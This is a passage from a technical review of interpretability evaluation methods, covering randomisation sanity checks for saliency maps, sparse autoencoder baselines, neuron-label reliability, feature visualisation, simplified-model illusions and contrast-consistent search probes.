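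Their evidence is a set of example maps, but it is compatible with Nie and colleagues' analysis. Training on a new task can change the convolutional layers, and a network that has learned to ignore baboons may stop passing on signals from baboon patches. A Guided Backpropagation map could then show which parts of a picture the network responds to without showing why it chose one class over another.

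Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One reason is that noise passes it. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of maps $A$ and $B$ within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small if $C_2$ is small. A method that drew random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect result. When Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures, they found an average SSIM of 0.0003 between gradient maps and random noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks themselves resemble noise, so part of their good performance may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

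The cascading version also leaves the lower layers intact until the last steps. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whatever weights the higher layers have. Correct maps from before and after randomisation would both leave the lake blank. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 and found that water and grass stayed unimportant. Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, change even less. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the scores for 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores, so a correct map should have stayed partly the same.

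Binder and colleagues also covered the most highlighted regions of each image with blurred copies and recorded how much the network's score fell. On this test, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient methods that beat it under randomisation. This supports Guided Backpropagation less than it seems to, because when a photograph contains a single object, any method that redraws the object will find good places to cover. Another test removes the highlighted pixels and then retrains the network on the damaged images, so that they are no longer unlike its training data. Sixt and colleagues note that in earlier work with this test, Guided Backpropagation and one of the gradient methods did worse than choosing pixels at random.

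Variants of the randomisation test answer some of these objections. Yona and Greenfeld's designed tasks deal with the confounding. To avoid half-random networks, researchers can randomise all the weights at once, or keep the network and image fixed and ask for the map of a different class. When Sixt and colleagues asked for a random class, the converging methods gave almost the same map, with an SSIM close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Noise would still pass all these variants, so researchers also need a test that noise fails, such as covering the highlighted regions.

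The critics accept that an explanation should depend on the weights, but they dispute how much the test can show. A method may fail because the task was unsuitable or the network changed too little, and it may pass because it produces noise. Researchers still use the test in its original form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests the maps of a new image model with cascading randomisation and reports low correlations with the original maps. It takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees, although noise would also have given low correlations.

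### Readable latents in random transformers

Random weights can also serve as a null control for SAEs, which is a run of the method where there is nothing learned to find. Unlike with heat maps, researchers have to train a new SAE on the random network's activations, so the latents will be different, but the score they receive can stay the same.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. One had Pythia's weights from before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token.

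The researchers scored each latent by having a language model label it and then use the label to judge whether the latent was active on the tokens marked in new texts. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in every layer they examined. The difference was larger on small models, and earlier researchers had found that such scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones.

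Another control suggests that the high scores depend on each token having a consistent embedding. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding with fresh noise every time a token appeared, so "Tuesday" had a different vector each time. The scores fell almost to chance. A random transformer normally receives the same vector for "Tuesday" every time. Its layers scramble the vector consistently, so an SAE can learn a latent for "Tuesday", and a language model can label it correctly.

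The mathematics is simple for a single random layer without ReLU units. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz+\text{noise}$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\,\text{noise},$$

which is again a sum of a few directions with the same $z$. The sparse structure of language, in which any particular word is rare, survives the random weights. ReLU layers may add sparsity of their own, because in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments a random network made even unstructured input easier to describe with few active latents. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. The control with fresh noise suggests that sparsity alone does not produce good labels and that the input also needs something consistent for a label to describe.

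A label such as "the word Tuesday" may be correct for a latent in a random transformer, in the sense that its response claim is true. But a high average score doesn't show that the SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract concepts, but it stayed low in random models, where latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

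Researchers still use automatic scores to measure interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that neurons in a new kind of sparse model score 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. This supports the claim that the sparse model's neurons are easier to label. Scoring a sparse model with random weights would show how much of the 0.866 comes from the text and the architecture.

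### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, each latent's decoder direction stays at its random starting value, so training can change only which inputs activate the latent. In the soft-frozen version, decoder directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

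They scored each version in four ways. The first was the share of variation in the activations that the SAE explained. The second was interpretability, tested by having a language model use each latent's label to sort 100 passages into those that activated the latent and those that did not. The third, sparse probing, measured how well the single best latent predicted a concept such as sentiment, with 0.5 as chance. The fourth, causal editing, replaced the values of some latents for one word with their values for another. Replacing "Paris" values with "Tokyo" values, for example, should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The causal editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

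In the paper's main comparison, the restricted versions scored about as well as trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

No single restricted version achieved all of these scores. The table gives results for one common SAE design (BatchTopK) on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 latents active.

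| Version | Variation explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing and came close on interpretability, but did clearly worse on probing. The frozen decoder came close on probing but was far behind on editing. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per measure across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, and the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variation explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for the overall result, although the gaps are small. On layer 12, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance in probing.

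The baseline for editing scores is about 0.5, because the score averages two measures and an edit that does nothing never changes the intended fact but always preserves the others. On Llama, one frozen decoder explained none of the variation and probed exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527, so the editing score hardly separates a working dictionary from a useless one there. On layer 12 of Gemma, the frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to the baseline, but the soft-frozen decoder's 0.728 is a real success.

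The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder could still train the encoder freely, so their good labels are weak evidence that labels would look good without learning. The version with a frozen encoder is a better test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent could reach a given true direction is below $10^{-315}$. This is correct for an exact match, but nearly every latent could reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that direction. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which reduces the new component to 0.31. The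 editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so small learned adjustments to random directions do seem to be enough for fairly high scores.

### High reconstruction without the true features

In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, where the correct dictionary is known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They gave four SAE designs the right number of latents and the right L0. In the more realistic version of the data, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

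The SAEs found mostly the commonest directions, and the way Korznikov and colleagues chose the frequencies explains why so few were enough for a good reconstruction score. The logarithm of the frequency was uniform between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$. The commonest 8% of directions therefore span the top $0.08\times4.3=0.344$ powers of ten, and they account for about

$$1-10^{-0.344}\approx 55\%$$

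of all activity. An SAE can miss more than nine directions in ten and still have most of what it needs to rebuild the data. The reconstruction score also failed to distinguish TopK from designs that recovered about a fifth as many directions.

Unequal frequencies are only part of the explanation. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a match with a cosine above 0.8.

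Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success is an artifact of this simple setting, because on Gemma its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. But their main argument is that the standard scores cannot be used to tell a correct dictionary from a poor one, and if that is right, similar scores on Gemma are no evidence about which dictionary is correct. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, the artificial collection with hierarchies and correlations. With 100 latents active, its average similarity to the true features was 0.825, and no other design exceeded 0.5.

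The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. It recommends training the restricted versions alongside any new design and comparing the two on each measure. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the result to make a similar point in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

### Random baselines and new seeds

A frozen decoder can score well on probing, but it would fail a comparison between seeds. If two runs each draw 73,728 directions uniformly at random in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, each direction's closest match in the other run will usually have a cosine of only about 0.09, below the usual cutoff of 0.7. The directions of the best-scoring frozen decoder would match more closely, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to follow the overall spread of the activations. The match would be closer still if massive activations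 put most of that spread along one direction.

Seed agreement also limits how far the frozen results extend to ordinary SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that decoder directions stayed close to their random starting values early in training, at a point when reconstruction was already nearly as good as it would get. They suggest that trained SAEs may work largely by making small adjustments to random directions. Suppose two latents from different seeds start out perpendicular and then move towards the same target $u$, each keeping a cosine of $\tau$ with its starting value. If $u$ is perpendicular to both starting values, the cosine between the two latents is

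$$1-\tau^2.$$

At the soft-frozen limit of $\tau=0.8$, this is only 0.36, and it reaches 0.7 only when both latents have moved far enough to bring $\tau$ down to about 0.55. So the half of GPT-2's latents that reappeared in nearly every one of Gerasimov and colleagues' runs must have moved well away from their random starting points. The suggestion remains plausible for latents that do not reappear, which were the majority in Paulo and Belrose's largest dictionaries.

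Latents for single tokens in a random transformer present the opposite problem. A second SAE trained on the same random transformer would probably find many of them again, because every run receives the same token vectors. This agreement between seeds would look like evidence of a learned feature, and only the comparison with a trained network would show that no learning was necessary. Neither check is designed to detect absorption. The latent for words that start with S, which does not activate on "short", could reappear in every run and score well above a random baseline while its label was still wrong about "short".

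## Labels that fit every input examined

Someone who labels the S latent from its strongest activations never sees "short", so the label fits every input they examine. A wrong label can also fit when the SAE has no fault. If two properties nearly always occur together in the data, a label that names either one will fit, even if the unit responds to only one.

### Wolves and snow

An invented example shows how good the fit can be. A researcher studies one unit of an image classifier with 1,000 photographs of animals. Of these, 100 show wolves, 96 of them in snow. Only four of the other 900 show snow. The unit is active exactly when the picture contains snow, but the researcher does not know this.

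The unit is active on 100 photographs, and 96 of them contain a wolf. If all snowy pictures activate it about equally, chance decides the ranking, and the probability that the ten that activate it most all show wolves is about 65%. The researcher labels the unit "wolf" and uses the label to predict whether the unit is active on each of the 1,000 photographs. The prediction is right for 992 of them. Another thousand photographs from the same source would give nearly the same result.

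The 992 photographs fit "snow" just as well. Only the other eight help the researcher choose between the labels, and the researcher could easily dismiss them as noise. A better test uses a crossed set, in which each property appears equally often with and without the other.

| Content | Ordinary photographs | Crossed set | Is the unit active? | Is "wolf" right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 96 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
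| Wolf without snow | 4 | 100 | No | No |
| Snow without a wolf | 4 | 100 | Yes | No |
| Neither | 896 | 100 | No | Yes |
| Accuracy of "wolf" | 99.2% | 50% | | |

On the crossed set, the label "wolf" is right half the time, while "snow" is always right. If the unit responded only to a wolf and snow together, each label would be right 75% of the time, so the crossed set would reveal that too. But crossing separates only the properties that someone thought to cross, so this set cannot separate snow from bright white backgrounds if all the snowy pictures are bright.

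### The same BERT neuron in different texts

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a neuron whose apparent meaning depended on where the sentences came from. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by the final-layer activation of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and ranked the sentences by the value of one neuron.

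Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences in the question-answering dataset described events and began with a date, while those in the novels described characters taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern.

To see how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences along a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. They found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

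The low figure for random sets shows that the annotators were not seeing patterns everywhere. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit. Similarly, readable latents in a random transformer are no evidence of learning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns mainly by the geometry of the data. BERT represents each sentence by 768 numbers, so two sentences can have the same value on one neuron and differ greatly on the other 767. The sentences in a collection that activate a neuron most lie at the collection's edge in one direction. These sentences are often about the same thing because BERT places similar sentences close together. Another collection occupies a different region, so the sentences at its edge in the same direction are about something else.

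There is evidence for both parts of this explanation. A simple linear classifier told the four collections apart with high accuracy. The researchers also compared the similarities among a neuron's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 when annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 when they had not. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are far below the maximum of 1, so clustering may not be the whole explanation. The number of patterns found per direction also varied between annotators, from 0.56 to 1.6.

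Some patterns did hold across collections. The researchers divided each neuron's range into five parts and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single collection, about a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in frequency, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% changed in the same direction in all four collections, but even that many would almost never occur by chance. BERT therefore has some directions with a general meaning, but most patterns found in one collection do not hold in all four.

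More varied text is an obvious remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings may avoid the illusion because its prompts come from at least two parts of a diverse collection. It also studies neurons that promote a particular next word, which should behave more consistently across contexts. The paper concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activation in only one kind of text.

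### Written labels put to the test

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with an automatic score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the whole set. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

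They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all the words and phrases that fit it and on nothing else. They checked the first half of the claim by having a language model list 20 examples of the labelled concept and put each into a sentence. They checked the second half by searching a large body of text for inputs that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the inputs that fitted a label activated the neuron, and the label covered only 50% of the inputs that activated it. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

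The labels were far better than random ones, which scored zero. But among these 300, a higher original score did not mean a more accurate label (the correlation was −0.1). The narrow range of the original scores, all between 0.8 and 1, may be part of the reason.

The main problem is how rarely the original score tests the cases that matter. It used ten text samples for each neuron, five with its strongest activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The label's mistake can show up only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random samples. If a share $p$ of all samples contain it, the probability of that is

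$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p.$$

If one sample in a thousand contained "2001", the mistake would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time. Scoring the label again on new samples of the same kind would usually give the same perfect score. Huang and colleagues' test would reveal the mistake at once, because half of its examples for the label would contain "2001".

They also tested whether the network uses the neurons as their labels suggest. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran this test on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, using groups of neurons whose labels named the relevant concept.

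On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the relevant words had much larger effects on every task, so the layers contained neurons that mattered, but the labels failed to identify them. No single neuron changed the model's answer in any task, which suggests that individual neurons may also be the wrong unit to label.

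Even an accurate label may leave out most of what a unit does. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 SAE latents that people had labelled by hand. The labellers used only 235 different labels, and they called 101 of the latents "plural nouns". The average label was about three words long. The label "plural nouns" could fit the examples for each of those 101 latents, but it does not distinguish the latents from one another.

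### Similar labels, different scores

If a label captures what a latent does, its score should not depend much on which examples the labelling model was given. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the ten examples drawn from a latent's 100 strongest, the language model that wrote the label, or the label's wording.

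They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ the variance of one latent's score when the procedure changes. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score, and estimates near 0 mean that the differences between latents do not last. The table covers two of their four scores. For the simulation score, a language model uses the label to predict how strong the activations are. For the detection score, it uses the label to sort active passages from inactive ones.

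| What changed | Simulation (Pythia, Apertus) | Detection (Pythia, Apertus) |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

Rewording a label hardly affected these scores, but drawing new examples almost completely changed how the latents ranked. For both scores, the ten best latents from two different draws overlapped about as much as two random lists would. Average scores over all latents changed much less, which hid the problem. Averages can also hide opposite effects of an intervention.

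Labels from different runs were very similar by measures of text similarity, even when their scores differed widely. A researcher could therefore get nearly the same label every time and still not know how well it predicts the latent's activity.

Some of this variation has causes other than bad labels. The detection score uses only about twenty passages per latent, so part of the variation is noise that a larger sample would reduce. The ICC can also be low because the latents' true scores are similar. A latent that scores well on one text collection and poorly on another may be specialised. But specialisation is a less likely explanation for differences between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text, and their top-ten lists under the simulation score overlapped even less than random lists would. Van der Ben and colleagues present their work as a test of reliability,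 not validity, so a score that passed it could still be high for labels such as "wolf".

### Pictures made to excite a unit

Researchers who study image networks can create inputs instead of relying on a fixed collection. In feature visualisation, a program starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's activation. The resulting picture is supposed to show what the unit detects. If it contains fur and pointed ears, the unit presumably detects cats.

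This assumes that the network processes the synthetic picture much as it processes a photograph of a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the assumption in Inception-V1, an unmodified image classifier. They used units in the last layer, where the right answer is known because each unit stands for one class. At every layer, they compared the activations for a synthetic picture with those for natural images of its class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 was the level between two natural images of the same class and 0 the level between natural images of different classes.

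In the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic image of a cat activated these layers about as differently from a real cat photo as a pizza photo would. The similarity rose in the last third. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and textures, so some difference there would be harmless, but the mismatch extended into layers that other researchers had described as detecting parts of objects. The test covered only the last-layer units of one network, and Geirhos and colleagues propose using it to check other methods and networks. They also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on natural images almost the same.

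Better methods of making the pictures would not solve a more basic problem. A picture shows where a unit's activation is highest, and little can be inferred from that about its activation on other inputs. For example, two units that take a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 could have activations $x^{10}$ and $x^{1/10}$. Both activations are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so the units have the same visualisation, but at $x=0.5$ their activations are about 0.001 and 0.93.

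Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone knows the inputs at which a unit $f$ has its minimum and maximum, together with the two values, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. They could always guess the midpoint, and would never be wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any rule, there is a unit with the same minimum and maximum for which the rule is wrong by at least this much on some input. This is true even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation never falls when an input rises. Full guarantees are possible only in very simple cases, such as when the activation is a straight-line function of one input.

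This is a worst-case result, so visualisations may still be informative about the networks that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to find hypotheses but not to confirm them. Labels based only on a unit's strongest natural examples need similar caution, because these examples also come from the top of the unit's activation range.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

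A researcher may study a network by replacing part of it with something simpler, rather than by labelling a unit. If the simplified network gives the same outputs, it seems reasonable to conclude that it has kept what matters. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) examined whether such a match extends to new kinds of input.

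Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. It does this with an attention head, which computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each earlier one, then takes information mainly from the positions whose keys best match the query. They simplified the keys and queries by keeping only the few directions along which these vectors varied most in a sample of training strings.

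The simplified model with four directions made nearly the same predictions as the full model on bracket arrangements that had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the full model was almost always right, but the simplified one often gave a different answer. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, a simplified model with eight directions failed at levels 11 and 12, where the full model succeeded.

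Another simplification, in which the head took information only from the single best-matching position, erred in the opposite direction. The simplified model's predictions agreed with the original's on everything except deeper nesting, where the simplified model was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied it would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the reduced keys and queries keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even level, and lose finer distinctions. The coarse information is usually enough for familiar strings, so those strings provide little evidence about whether the model uses the coarse information or the finer distinctions. The results are averages over models trained from three seeds, and the gap was consistent, so training another model would not have exposed the mistake.

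A similar gap appeared in somewhat larger models trained on Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head that seems to do this copying left 75% of such predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. The gaps might shrink if researchers also used unfamiliar inputs when choosing which directions to keep.

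### Labels with a stated range

An explanation can be useful even if it holds only for some inputs. The label "wolf" predicts the unit's activity with 99.2% accuracy as long as the photographs come from the same source. Bolukbasi and colleagues allow for such explanations with "dataset-level concepts", which correspond to a direction only within the region of activation space that a dataset occupies. On this view, "song meanings" could be a fair description of neuron 221 for someone who works only with Quora questions.

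This defends the response claim well but the use claim less well, because a unit can be active on wolves throughout the stated range while later layers use its activation as information about snow. Someone who increased that activation to make the network classify an image as a wolf would get the wrong result even on ordinary photographs.

The range of inputs a label fits also needs testing, since the label doesn't show where it stops working. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Converting a text from one alphabet to the other changes the letters but not the words or the meaning. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The latents selected from Gemma 3 27B had labels about content and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian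 paraphrase.

At layer 53, these latents failed to activate on 7.3% of English rewordings, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. For example, a latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. In a manual check, the labels were mostly accurate for the examples that activated the latents most strongly.

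Selection partly explains the difference between English and Serbian, because Karne chose only latents that responded to the English original. It cannot explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, because Karne used neither Serbian version to choose the latents. Some misses may come from the SAEs, whose L0 of 10 to 20 was low enough to make mixed latents likely. A more general latent may also have responded in place of the one that failed. Karne concludes that a label describes a latent's behaviour on the kinds of input the model knows best.

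A finding can also partly carry over to new inputs for a group of neurons but not for the individual neurons in it. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) looked for neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predict when the model will make up an answer. It used three sets of questions, and no neuron was selected on all three. Classifiers built from the neurons selected on one set still worked to some extent on the others. The one trained on biomedical questions scored 0.97 on its own set and 0.63 and 0.65 on the others, where 0.5 is chance. "Hallucination neuron" is therefore too broad a label for any of these neurons, although each group captures something that the question sets share.

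Explanations can agree very closely within one range of inputs without that agreement extending to the next, as a study of maize trials illustrates. In *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) explained models of crop yield, not the inside of a neural network, but they measured agreement within a range separately from agreement between ranges. Each explanation was a list of 16 numbers showing how conditions such as heat and water affected the crop. They built one explanation from earlier years and another from the following year, then compared the two by cosine similarity.

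The explanations for average yield carried over well, with a median similarity of 0.83. The researchers also explained how the effect of a plant's genes on yield depended on the environment. For the target years 2020 to 2023, repeating this analysis on resampled data from the same context gave similarities of 0.77 to 0.95, but the similarity between past years and the next was only 0.01 to 0.36. The explanation carried over worst in 2020, when the measurements of the genetic effect were most reliable.

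Detailed explanations do not always fail this way. When the researchers applied the same method to grain moisture, the finer explanation carried over with a median similarity of 0.86. They cannot explain why the result for yield was different, but small samples and changes in growing conditions are both possible reasons.

The similarity for the finer yield explanation also depended on how they divided the data. It was 0.51 when they split the trials at random, so that both halves contained fields from the same years, and 0.30 when they used only past years to explain a future one. To claim that an explanation will hold next season, a researcher therefore has to keep a whole season out of the data used to build it.

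## Answers and self-explanations that stay consistent across prompts

Researchers can also vary the wording of a language model's prompts. They can give the model a statement and its negation, or ask the same question in several ways, and check whether the answers are consistent. Some use this consistency to search a model's activations for knowledge. Others use it to judge a model's explanations of its own reasoning.

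### A search for consistent answers

A language model may write something false even when its activations contain the right answer, for example because it is imitating people who share a misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find the answer without labelled examples. They turned each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activation for each. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that a probe could not just detect which word came last.

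They then trained a linear probe that gives each text a number $p$ between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. With $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ as the two texts for question $i$, training minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, is low only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Neither term uses the right answers. Burns and colleagues hoped the probe would find them anyway, because they expected few other features of a language model to be consistent in this way.

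Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much between wordings of the prompt as that of direct answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS stayed above 80%.

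### Zero loss for an irrelevant property

The loss doesn't determine what a probe tracks. Suppose a researcher forms each pair by adding "True" to one copy of a statement and "False" to another. One probe could track whether the resulting text is correct. Another could give the "True" version a probability of 1 if the statement is about an animal, and the "False" version a probability of 1 if it isn't.

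| Statement | Correctness probe ("True", "False") | Animal probe ("True", "False") |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Sharks are mammals | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Paris is in France | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Rome is in Spain | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe gives two probabilities that add up to one, and one of them is zero. Both probes therefore have a loss of exactly zero, although the animal probe is right about only two of the four statements. All $2^4=16$ ways to fill in such a column have zero loss, and only one of them is the truth. Another is the exact reverse of the truth. Because it has the same loss, Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading of the probe was more accurate, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%.

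Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that, for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe sorts the questions by that property and has the lowest possible loss. They also proved that, for a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be transformed into one that sorts the questions in any other way and has the same loss. In Schupbach's terms, checking a statement against its negation rules out probes that give the same answer to both, but it can't rule out any rival property of the question.

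The theorems do not show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. A probe that detected only animals would give both texts in a pair the same number, so the animal probe has to detect a combination, "animal" with "True" or "no animal" with "False". A linear probe can do that only if the activations have a direction for the combination. But correctness is the same kind of combination, since a text is correct if it pairs a true statement with "True" or a false one with "False". Removing all such combinations from the activations would therefore remove the one that CCS is meant to find.

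### Banana, shed and Alice

To find out what CCS learns in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added a distracting word to prompts that asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights. Many sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word, and accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to chance.

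In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews, and included a sentence like "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The banana probes had split into two groups, so anyone comparing seeds would have noticed a problem. The Alice probes agreed with each other, which would have looked like good evidence for the wrong answer. Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong label for what the probes detected. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe that checked whether the word in Alice's sentence matched the word at the end of the prompt would behave identically.

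The effect was weaker when the distraction was less explicit. In a topic-classification test, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers about companies, while two simpler methods stayed accurate. With an instruction-tuned model, the film-review result was also equally clear only after the prompt repeated Alice's view several times with emphasis.

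One of the simpler methods uses the first principal component of the differences between paired activations and does not use consistency. It still agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would agree with each other. But both methods start from the same paired activations, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that both find whichever feature is most prominent in them.

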